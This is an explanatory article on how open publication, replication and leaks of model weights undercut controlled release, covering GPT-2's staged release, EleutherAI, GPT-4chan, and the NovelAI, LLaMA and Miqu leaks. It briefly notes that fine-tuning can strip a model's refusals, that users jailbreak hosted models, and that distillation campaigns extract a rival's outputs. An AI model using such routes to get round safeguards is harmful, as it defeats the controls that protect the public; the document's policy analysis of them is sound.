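# How open publication, replication and leaks complicate the controlled release of powerful AI models

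## Model weights, hosted access and three routes to public availability

The AI model behind a product like ChatGPT or Claude is a large file. Its developer can publish the file for anyone to download, keep it on company servers and let people use it from there, or keep it entirely private. *Controlled release* means any arrangement in which a developer or a government decides who may use a model, how, and when. The usual reason is fear of misuse, since a model that helps a security team find flaws in its own software also helps attackers find them. The practice drew wide attention in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first. Since then, controlled models or close equivalents have repeatedly reached the public because developers chose to publish them, outside groups built and published comparable models, or the models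 leaked.

### What weights are and what a copy costs

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. Training begins with more or less arbitrary values, and a computer adjusts them in small steps, using vast amounts of text or images, until the calculation they define gives good outputs. Someone who has the weights, a short program to run them and suitable computers can use the model without anyone's permission. They can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a small dataset, to add abilities or remove its refusals to help with harmful requests.

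Training is expensive, and most of the money goes on finding out what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs behind released models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

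A trained model's weights are easy to copy. Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* puts the compressed download at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer at a gigabit per second.

Anyone who downloads a model also needs hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Anyone could download it, but running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines makes running a model easier, and some small models run on a personal computer. Hardware requirements limit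 how many people can use a large published model, but they don't let the developer choose who those people are.

### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

Under *hosted access*, the provider keeps the weights file. People type into a website, or their programs send requests through an API (application programming interface), and they receive only the output. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explained that weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can apply to a task. Hosted access lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

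A model's host can control who uses it by vetting applicants, requiring a login and blocking accounts. It can also monitor users' requests and limit how quickly they make them. If the host repairs the model or adds a filter, the change reaches every user at once. If harm turns up later, the host can disable one ability or withdraw the whole model.

A publisher of weights gives all this up on release. Licence terms may forbid certain uses, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. The publisher can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that people who exploit a flaw have good reason not to install the correction.

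Researchers at Microsoft worried about the offensive outputs of their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone determined enough could find substitute code online. Shevlane concludes from this that technical know-how has no "sweet spot" of disclosure, at which the recipient knows enough for good uses but too little for bad ones.

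Publication is also irreversible, so a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't withdraw the weights once they are public. Even people who favour publishing weights have to plan around this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, started from an existing set of safety protocols. It found that many of them needed substitutes because they worked only if the developer could gate access, monitor use or roll back a release.

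In practice, the contrast between published weights and hosted access is somewhat less sharp. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people store and share models, can delete a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes deletion as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones will find a copy elsewhere. Companies that run published models for paying customers can also monitor for abuse if they choose to. Providers of hosted models, meanwhile, miss some abuse. Users trick these models into answering forbidden requests (*jailbreaking*), and even a provider that reads every query learns little about what people do with the answers.

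A host's control over a model also affects honest users. Kapoor and colleagues mention that providers regularly retire old models, which leaves scientists unable to repeat their experiments, and that safety filters hinder some legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online, including toxic speech. A hospital may want to run a model on its own machines so that patient data never leaves the building. Under hosted access, a handful of large companies also normally decide what counts as acceptable use. Shevlane took this last objection seriously and answered that developers could hand the decision to outside bodies, or governments could regulate it. That is possible in principle, but somebody would have to build such bodies.

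The two camps are closer than the slogans make them sound. Seger and colleagues accept that open publication has done more good than harm so far, and argue for holding back only some highly capable models, at least initially. Kapoor and colleagues do not deny that published models carry risks, but they ask critics to measure *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

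### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have more than two choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed five years of releases and arranged them in six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions or wider access over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI), four sizes over nine months |
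| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Staged release is more a timetable for moving between levels of access than a level of its own. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. Leaks can also disrupt the timetable. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after that.

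A developer must also choose between *gated* access, for people it has selected, and public access. Gating works tolerably well when the model runs on a host's own servers, because the provider can cut off a user who breaks the rules. It works much less well for downloads, because a researcher who receives the file can forward it. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism but still thinks the barrier has some value. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, worry that a single scale from closed to open hides differences in the access one developer gives to different groups, such as weights for auditors and a chat window for the public.

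An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the training data and code are public. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for the term, requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, according to the definition quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025). Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because they come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. Critics use the term "open washing" when a company takes credit for openness on such terms.

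A model's weights matter most for controlling access, because a person who has them can run and alter the model regardless of licence. Training data and code also matter, because they let outsiders repeat the training and build their own versions.

### Publication, replication and leaks

Markus Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential case for regulating the most capable models, describes how a model's abilities spread through open-sourcing, reproduction and theft. Defined slightly more broadly, these are the three routes by which controlled models or their equivalents have become public.

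In *deliberate publication*, a developer posts the weights because it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that its business gains from wide use. Everyone else has to accept the consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders once the weights are public.

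*Replication* means building a comparable model without the original's weights. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later, a group of outside researchers published OpenFold, which performed about as well and needed much less training data. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that others commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years, though they warned that their examples were not necessarily typical. Replication makes a model available to the public only when the people who replicate it also publish their version. One of the paper's examples, DeepMind's Gopher, followed OpenAI's GPT-3 by seven months, but DeepMind did not release it, so the public gained no access to a comparable model.

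Denain and Wu offer a reason why followers can manage at a fraction of the leader's cost. If most of a leader's budget goes on experiments, a follower can skip many of them by picking up the answers from papers, rumours and the behaviour of the finished model. Such a follower should devote a larger share of its research computing to final training runs, and Denain and Wu checked company accounts for signs of this. The share was about 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax, against 10% at OpenAI, but at Z.ai it was only 12%. With three companies and wide margins of error, the idea remains plausible but unproven.

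Leaks come in two kinds, which differ in what the developer can do afterward. In a *weight leak*, a copy of the weights spreads without the developer's consent, either through a break-in or because someone with permission to hold it passed it on. The result is much like publication and just as permanent. In an *access leak*, people use a hosted model that its provider meant to keep from them, for instance with a shared password or a stolen API key, but don't obtain the weights. The provider can end the leak by closing the account, but can't undo what the intruders did in the meantime.

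The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2022 breach at the image-generation company NovelAI. It also depends on a narrow sense of "theft" that excludes the case of Meta's LLaMA. Users posted that model's weights online within about a week of its release to approved researchers in 2023.

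*Distillation*, which falls between these categories, means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University produced Alpaca, a rough imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model. This was neither a weight leak, since nobody copied OpenAI's weights, nor independent replication, since the work depended on access to OpenAI's model. Such access may be permitted, as when a paying customer saves the answers, or illicit. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax ran a distillation campaign against Claude and extracted more than 13 million exchanges. A host that notices distillation can cut off access to the teacher, but by then someone else has the student's weights.

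### Four assumptions behind a rule that controls access

A rule about who may use a model works only if four conditions are met: few parties hold the model, they can prevent people they did not choose from obtaining the file or using the model, they can withdraw access from someone who already has it, and no equivalent model is available elsewhere.

| Route | Few hold it | They can keep it | They can withdraw it | No equivalent elsewhere |
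|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate publication | Fails | Given up by choice | Fails | Fails for rivals' similar models |
| Replication, then publication | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Weight leak | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails for rivals' similar models |
| Access leak | Holds | Fails for use, holds for the file | Holds | Holds |
| Distillation | Holds | Fails if the access was illicit | Holds for the teacher only | Fails in part, and fully only if the student is good and public |

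A developer can influence most of what this table describes. It can protect the file with better security, protect accounts with closer vetting, and keep the power to withdraw access by hosting the model. It has little control over the last column, because a competitor in another country may publish a model nearly as good even if the developer guards its own perfectly.

Controlling access to one model therefore limits access to an *ability* only until someone publishes a comparable model, and people whom the rule does not bind mostly decide when that happens. Control can still be worthwhile because a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest capability of its time, may have no substitute for a while, and defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare in other ways. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of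 the leading open-weight ones. Whether a particular rule provided useful time or restricted something people could already download depends on the model and the date.

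## GPT-2, 2019: staged release and independent replication

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues text a user gives it, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, gathered from links that Reddit users had upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), which is tiny by 2026 standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts at familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

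OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published a version about a twelfth of the size. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model and publish their copy. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

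The idea of releasing GPT-2 in steps came after the first release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) dates the term "staged release" to May, when OpenAI published the next larger version. OpenAI released the full model in November.

| Date in 2019 | Size published (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
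| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.

### What OpenAI did between the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. The company gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied how readers respond to the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

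OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from sharing the model. Partners had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. These terms gave OpenAI a lot of power over the people examining its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access over unflattering results.

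Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, a person picked the most readable outputs. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

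A follow-up survey used stories that people had not hand-picked. Each model generated 300 stories from the opening sentence of a *Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. Two hundred people per model each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Some respondents suspected fake news, but none indicated that they doubted a human had written it. Many excused errors they had noticed because the story seemed plausible overall.

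OpenAI gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. It was sensible to consider the marginal change, but the baseline was the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had published in August. That version had brought a larger increase over its predecessor. In the post releasing it, OpenAI wrote that research on how convincing such text was made it more cautious about releasing language models.

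Attempts to detect GPT-2's text had mixed results. In May, OpenAI tested a simple classifier on a set of samples, half of them machine-written. It classified 88% of the samples correctly when the machine-written half came from the smallest model, and 74% when it came from the largest. Accuracy on the largest model rose to 93% when OpenAI limited the model to the 40 most likely options for each word, which makes the text more predictable. By November, OpenAI had a better detector that caught the largest model's text about 95% of the time.

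That was still too low for a filter working alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and a detector misclassifies 5% of both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five flagged posts will be false positives.

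Fine-tuning made detection even harder. The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies quickly picked up its vocabulary and arguments. In a small trial, an existing detector missed most of this output. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts would have been grounds for suspicion.

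OpenAI also looked for actual misuse of GPT-2, mainly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no sign that anyone was writing code to carry out these plans. This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about criminal groups or states, which don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also mention, without elaborating, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

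### Grover, Leahy and OpenGPT-2

In May 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest GPT-2 model, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a news generator based on GPT-2's published design. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the withheld model. A user supplies details such as a headline, a date and the name of an outlet, and Grover writes the article. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had people rate articles from propaganda sites for trustworthiness. The human-written originals averaged 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Gathering the data cost about $10,000, and training the largest model cost about $25,000.

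The Grover team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied. It argued that sharing Grover would help defenders because the model was also the best detector of its own articles, identifying them with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative. Rowan Zellers added in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that a serious adversary could afford to train something larger and would be unlikely to use Grover's weights.

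OpenAI's experiments weaken the argument that defenders need the weights. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to generate text, and it beat a detector of similar size built on GPT-2. Training a detector also requires examples of a model's output, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 of them for each version and setting in May. But researchers who want to know what a fine-tuned GPT-2 can do, such as the Middlebury group, do need the weights or something close to them.

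In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He reports in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive processors through a research programme, with no formal application. He had already published a smaller copy that was slightly bigger than OpenAI's May release, making his the largest GPT-2-style model anyone could download at the time.

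OpenAI staff talked to Leahy for an hour but did not persuade him to keep his model private. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then persuaded him with an argument about precedent: somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy did not release the model, though he stood by most of his original case for publishing it.

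It was also a poor copy. Leahy's *Addendum* gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy scored 43.79. On another they scored 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but OpenAI had not published every detail of its training, and the differences between his training and OpenAI's affected the result.

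Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, succeeded where Leahy had failed. They published OpenGPT-2 in late August, within days of OpenAI's third release. Their model had the full 1.5 billion parameters and predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Google again provided the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2* (2019).

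Gokaslan and Cohen gave two reasons for publishing. First, OpenAI's strategy relied on the assumption that GPT-2 was hard to replicate, but if two newcomers could do it, many others could too. Second, like the Grover team, they believed that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Their dataset has stayed in use longer than their model. OpenAI never released its own dataset, and in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan called theirs a de facto industry standard.

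The Brown students adapted Grover's code and reused the tool for splitting text into units that OpenAI had published with its small models, so the staged release itself helped them build their replication. Google helped all three teams with computing, so it alone could have slowed them down.

### Whether the delay was worth it

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. For six months GPT-2 stayed scarce partly because people OpenAI did not control chose not to publish. Such restraint is fragile, because when any one of many people can act alone, the person who sees the least risk decides for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described this general problem as the "unilateralist's curse". OpenAI could not tell how soon another group might publish because, as Solaiman and colleagues report, it was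 largely unable to learn how far other groups had got.

After OpenGPT-2 was released, withholding the weights could no longer keep a model of this quality from the public. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also concludes that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have built a private copy before defenders were ready. OpenAI continued to withhold its own weights for about ten weeks after OpenGPT-2's release. In its November announcement, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

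People in the field disagreed about the demonstration's value. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, but might be useful as a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment.

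During the delay, researchers measured for the first time how readers' trust in GPT-2's stories changed with the size of the model, and how well extremist fine-tuning worked on it. But Cornell could have surveyed readers just as well after publication. Withholding the model gave OpenAI the chance to act on a bad result, but only until late August. After that, a bad result about the full model could have changed OpenAI's plans but not what the public could download. No result stopped a release, although the findings on extremist text and on detection were hardly reassuring.

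Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, later estimated that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Such research can inform a release only if it finishes before others replicate the model. Replicating GPT-2 took six months, and such work has since become much cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program that retrains the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch.

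Some also hoped that GPT-2 would change how researchers share their work. Shevlane's doctoral study *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found minor successes and generally slow progress. Researchers expect one another to publish their software promptly, and those who wanted to restrict it met resistance.

### GPT-3 and EleutherAI's open models

OpenAI did not use a staged release for its next model, GPT-3. It described the model in May 2020 and from June offered it only as a hosted service. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

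EleutherAI, a grassroots collective of researchers, soon set out to build an open counterpart. The Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* names Leahy among EleutherAI's founders, so the student who had held back his GPT-2 copy was now helping to lead an effort to publish large models. The collective trained its own models from scratch and posted the weights for anyone to download.

| Original | Open counterpart | Published | Parameters | Share of the original's size | Time since the original's announcement |
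|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 1.5% | 10 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3% | 12 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11% | 20 months |

GPT-J, sometimes described as comparable to GPT-3, was comparable only to a smaller GPT-3 of about its own size, and was well behind the 175-billion-parameter model. Nobody published a model of that full size for anyone to download until July 2022, more than two years after GPT-3's announcement, when an international research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, since better data or longer training can make up for smaller size, but the gap between GPT-J and the largest GPT-3 was too wide to close that way.

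The longer lag for GPT-3 is more likely due to the cost of training than to hosted access. The people who replicated GPT-2 didn't have the full model's weights either, so keeping GPT-3's weights on a server put replicators at no new disadvantage. But Google could casually lend a student enough computing to train a GPT-2, while a model a hundred times larger needed far more. Hosting did let OpenAI serve customers during those two years while keeping the power to cut them off.

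EleutherAI had no such power over GPT-J. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the model on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racist and extremist content. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the board without telling users what it was. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done.

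The Middlebury researchers had run roughly the same experiment on GPT-2 in 2019 under a contract with OpenAI. Kilcher, however, used a model four times as large, needed no one's permission and tried it on people who had not agreed to take part. The immediate harm was probably small, given what /pol/ was already like. Hugging Face could take down GPT-4chan, but anyone with GPT-J and a similar collection of posts could make another.

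## NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral, 2022 to 2024: three leaks of model weights

The teams that replicated GPT-2 and GPT-3 had to train their own models. When weights leak, people who download them get the original model without having to train one. Between October 2022 and January 2024, three companies lost control of weights they had meant to keep private or share only with a few selected recipients.

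| Company | Date of leak | Who let the weights go | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | 6 October 2022 | An intruder | Image generators and source code |
| Meta | 2 or 3 March 2023 | Someone with a copy meant for approved researchers | LLaMA, a family of text generators |
| Mistral | 28 January 2024 | An employee of an early customer | A compressed copy of an older text generator, "Miqu" |

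### NovelAI: a break-in

NovelAI is a subscription service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. Its owner, the American company Anlatan, opened the image generator to subscribers on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, where it kept its code. NovelAI announced on Twitter that proprietary software and source code had leaked. The stolen files included the image models, which soon circulated as a torrent, a download that users share without a central server. In a later complaint to GitHub, Anlatan (2022) accused one user of distributing "our model and development code".

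The public already had most of what leaked from NovelAI. According to the company, its oldest anime model is based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights anyone could download from August 2022. The leak added a much better anime style, and it mainly hurt NovelAI, a small company whose customers could now get its product for free. NovelAI itself later published the weights of its oldest anime model, apparently in August 2024. That model appears to be from the same generation as the leaked one.

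### LLaMA: from approved researchers to a torrent in a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four text generators with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them but planned to share the weights only with approved applicants. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. It promised to judge each case separately and required a licence that forbade commercial use. Meta said the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but it also wanted to help researchers who could not afford to train such models.

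This was a gated download, the arrangement that Solaiman calls technically unreliable. Meta was relying on every approved applicant, and everyone with access to their computers, to keep the files private. A leak becomes more likely as more people hold copies. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

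LLaMA leaked about a week after its release. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the torrent link on the forum 4chan to Friday (3 March). Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to Thursday evening and attributes it to a user called "llamanon", who posted the smallest and largest versions. Someone then used Meta's GitHub page to suggest adding the link to the official instructions.

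Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement for Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of sharing models with researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up open research.

The leak mattered because LLaMA performed well for its size. Anyone could already download BLOOM, but few people had the hardware to run a model that large. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the LLaMA family as a whole outscored GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests and Google's much larger PaLM on all but two.

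Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and ended up "in the worst place of all", because every malicious actor who wanted the model could use it while cautious people still could not. That is a fair description of companies, whose lawyers would not let them build on a leaked file with a noncommercial licence. It fits hobbyists and students less well, since thousands of them downloaded LLaMA without malice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried in his newsletter that nobody knew all that such models could do, so each widely distributed one created another chance that somebody would find a dangerous ability in it.

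### What outsiders built in March 2023

The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared. The program runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor, without the expensive graphics chips that such models normally need. Gerganov could write it so quickly because he had been working on the underlying mathematical library since September 2022 and had already used it for a speech-recognition model.

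Much of the saving comes from *quantisation*, storing each weight less precisely. The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights, which take up about 13.4 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. At 4 bits they take up about 3.4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a cheap laptop. The largest version shrinks from about 130 gigabytes to 33. Rounding the weights loses some accuracy, but usually not enough to spoil the model. By 13 March people had the smallest LLaMA running on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

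llama.cpp came without weights, so its users had to find their own. For most of them that meant the leaked copy. The program has long outlived its first purpose and now runs models from many developers, and Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Somebody would surely have written a tool like it sooner or later. The leak supplied a large crowd of people with a reason to use one immediately.

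On 13 March the Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, their cheap imitation of ChatGPT. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, because Meta had not trained it to. The researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 example instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours on eight rented processors, for less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the team's own judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges used fairly short, everyday requests and Alpaca readily made up facts.

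Alpaca was only partly a product of the leak, though it is often described as one. Stanford was the sort of institution Meta meant to serve, and its researchers could have done the work without the leak on 4chan. They took their public demonstration offline within days, citing its cost and its false statements, and did not at first publish Alpaca's weights. But they did publish the 52,000 examples and the training code. Anyone who had downloaded the leaked weights could then repeat the experiment, and within days a programmer had a version that trained in a few hours on one consumer graphics card.

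Other university researchers tried to respect Meta's terms. The team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA a few weeks later, published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these differences to LLaMA's original weights to get a working model. This would have limited Vicuna to people Meta had approved, but the leaked copy of LLaMA worked just as well.

People who favour open models saw in this activity a repeat of what followed the publication of Stable Diffusion, when outsiders quickly produced tools and improvements that the developer had not thought of. But the same few weeks also showed that it took little money to turn raw weights into an assistant that followed instructions, and that whoever did the training could decide which requests, if any, it would refuse. LLaMA itself had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a malicious user had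 no such training to remove.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (US Senate, 2023). Their deadline for a reply was 15 June, according to Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*.

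The senators mainly complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), Senator Hawley's office described the company's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal. The senators also compared how LLaMA and ChatGPT responded to a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of a difficult situation. ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note.

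The senators' concerns about the vetting were well founded, but they offered less evidence of harm. They warned of spam, fraud and malware, but the actual uses they cited included creating profiles for the dating app Tinder, according to HeySoCal's *Senators voice concerns over Meta’s AI language model LLaMA*. The lack of dramatic cases is only mildly reassuring, because three months is a short time for abuse to come to light and a fraudster who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer.

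Zuckerberg declined VentureBeat's request for comment on the letter, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "open science" at a company meeting that week. Meta's clearest reply was to release Llama 2, together with Microsoft, on 18 July. This time anyone who accepted the licence could get the weights, in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters, and use them commercially. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and forbade using the model's output to improve rival language models.

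Meta had also done more about safety. Llama 2 came in chat versions trained with about 1.4 million human comparisons of answers, and the people making the comparisons labelled safety separately. The company had therefore addressed the senators' criticism about safeguards, but had done the opposite of what they wanted on access.

The leak may have forced Meta to release later models openly, though the order of events doesn't prove it. The leak did change what Meta stood to lose. After March, restricting LLaMA to researchers protected nobody, and projects such as llama.cpp had shown that outsiders would improve Meta's models for free. In April Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would benefit if the industry standardised on its tools and others improved them, which sounds much like a lesson from the previous month.

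But Meta had strong reasons to open its models anyway. It made its money from advertising and had no large business selling access to a model, so it gave up less by publishing one than OpenAI would have. It had a long record of publishing AI software, and had already written of "democratizing access" in its February announcement. Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, according to its documentation, so work on the model began before the leak, though this doesn't show how Meta planned to release it. VentureBeat reported in June, after the leak but before the release, that a commercial version was coming. No public document shows what Meta would have done without the leak. The leak probably made it easier to argue inside the company for an open Llama 2, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

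Llama 2 also gave businesses something that the leak never could, namely permission to build products on the model.

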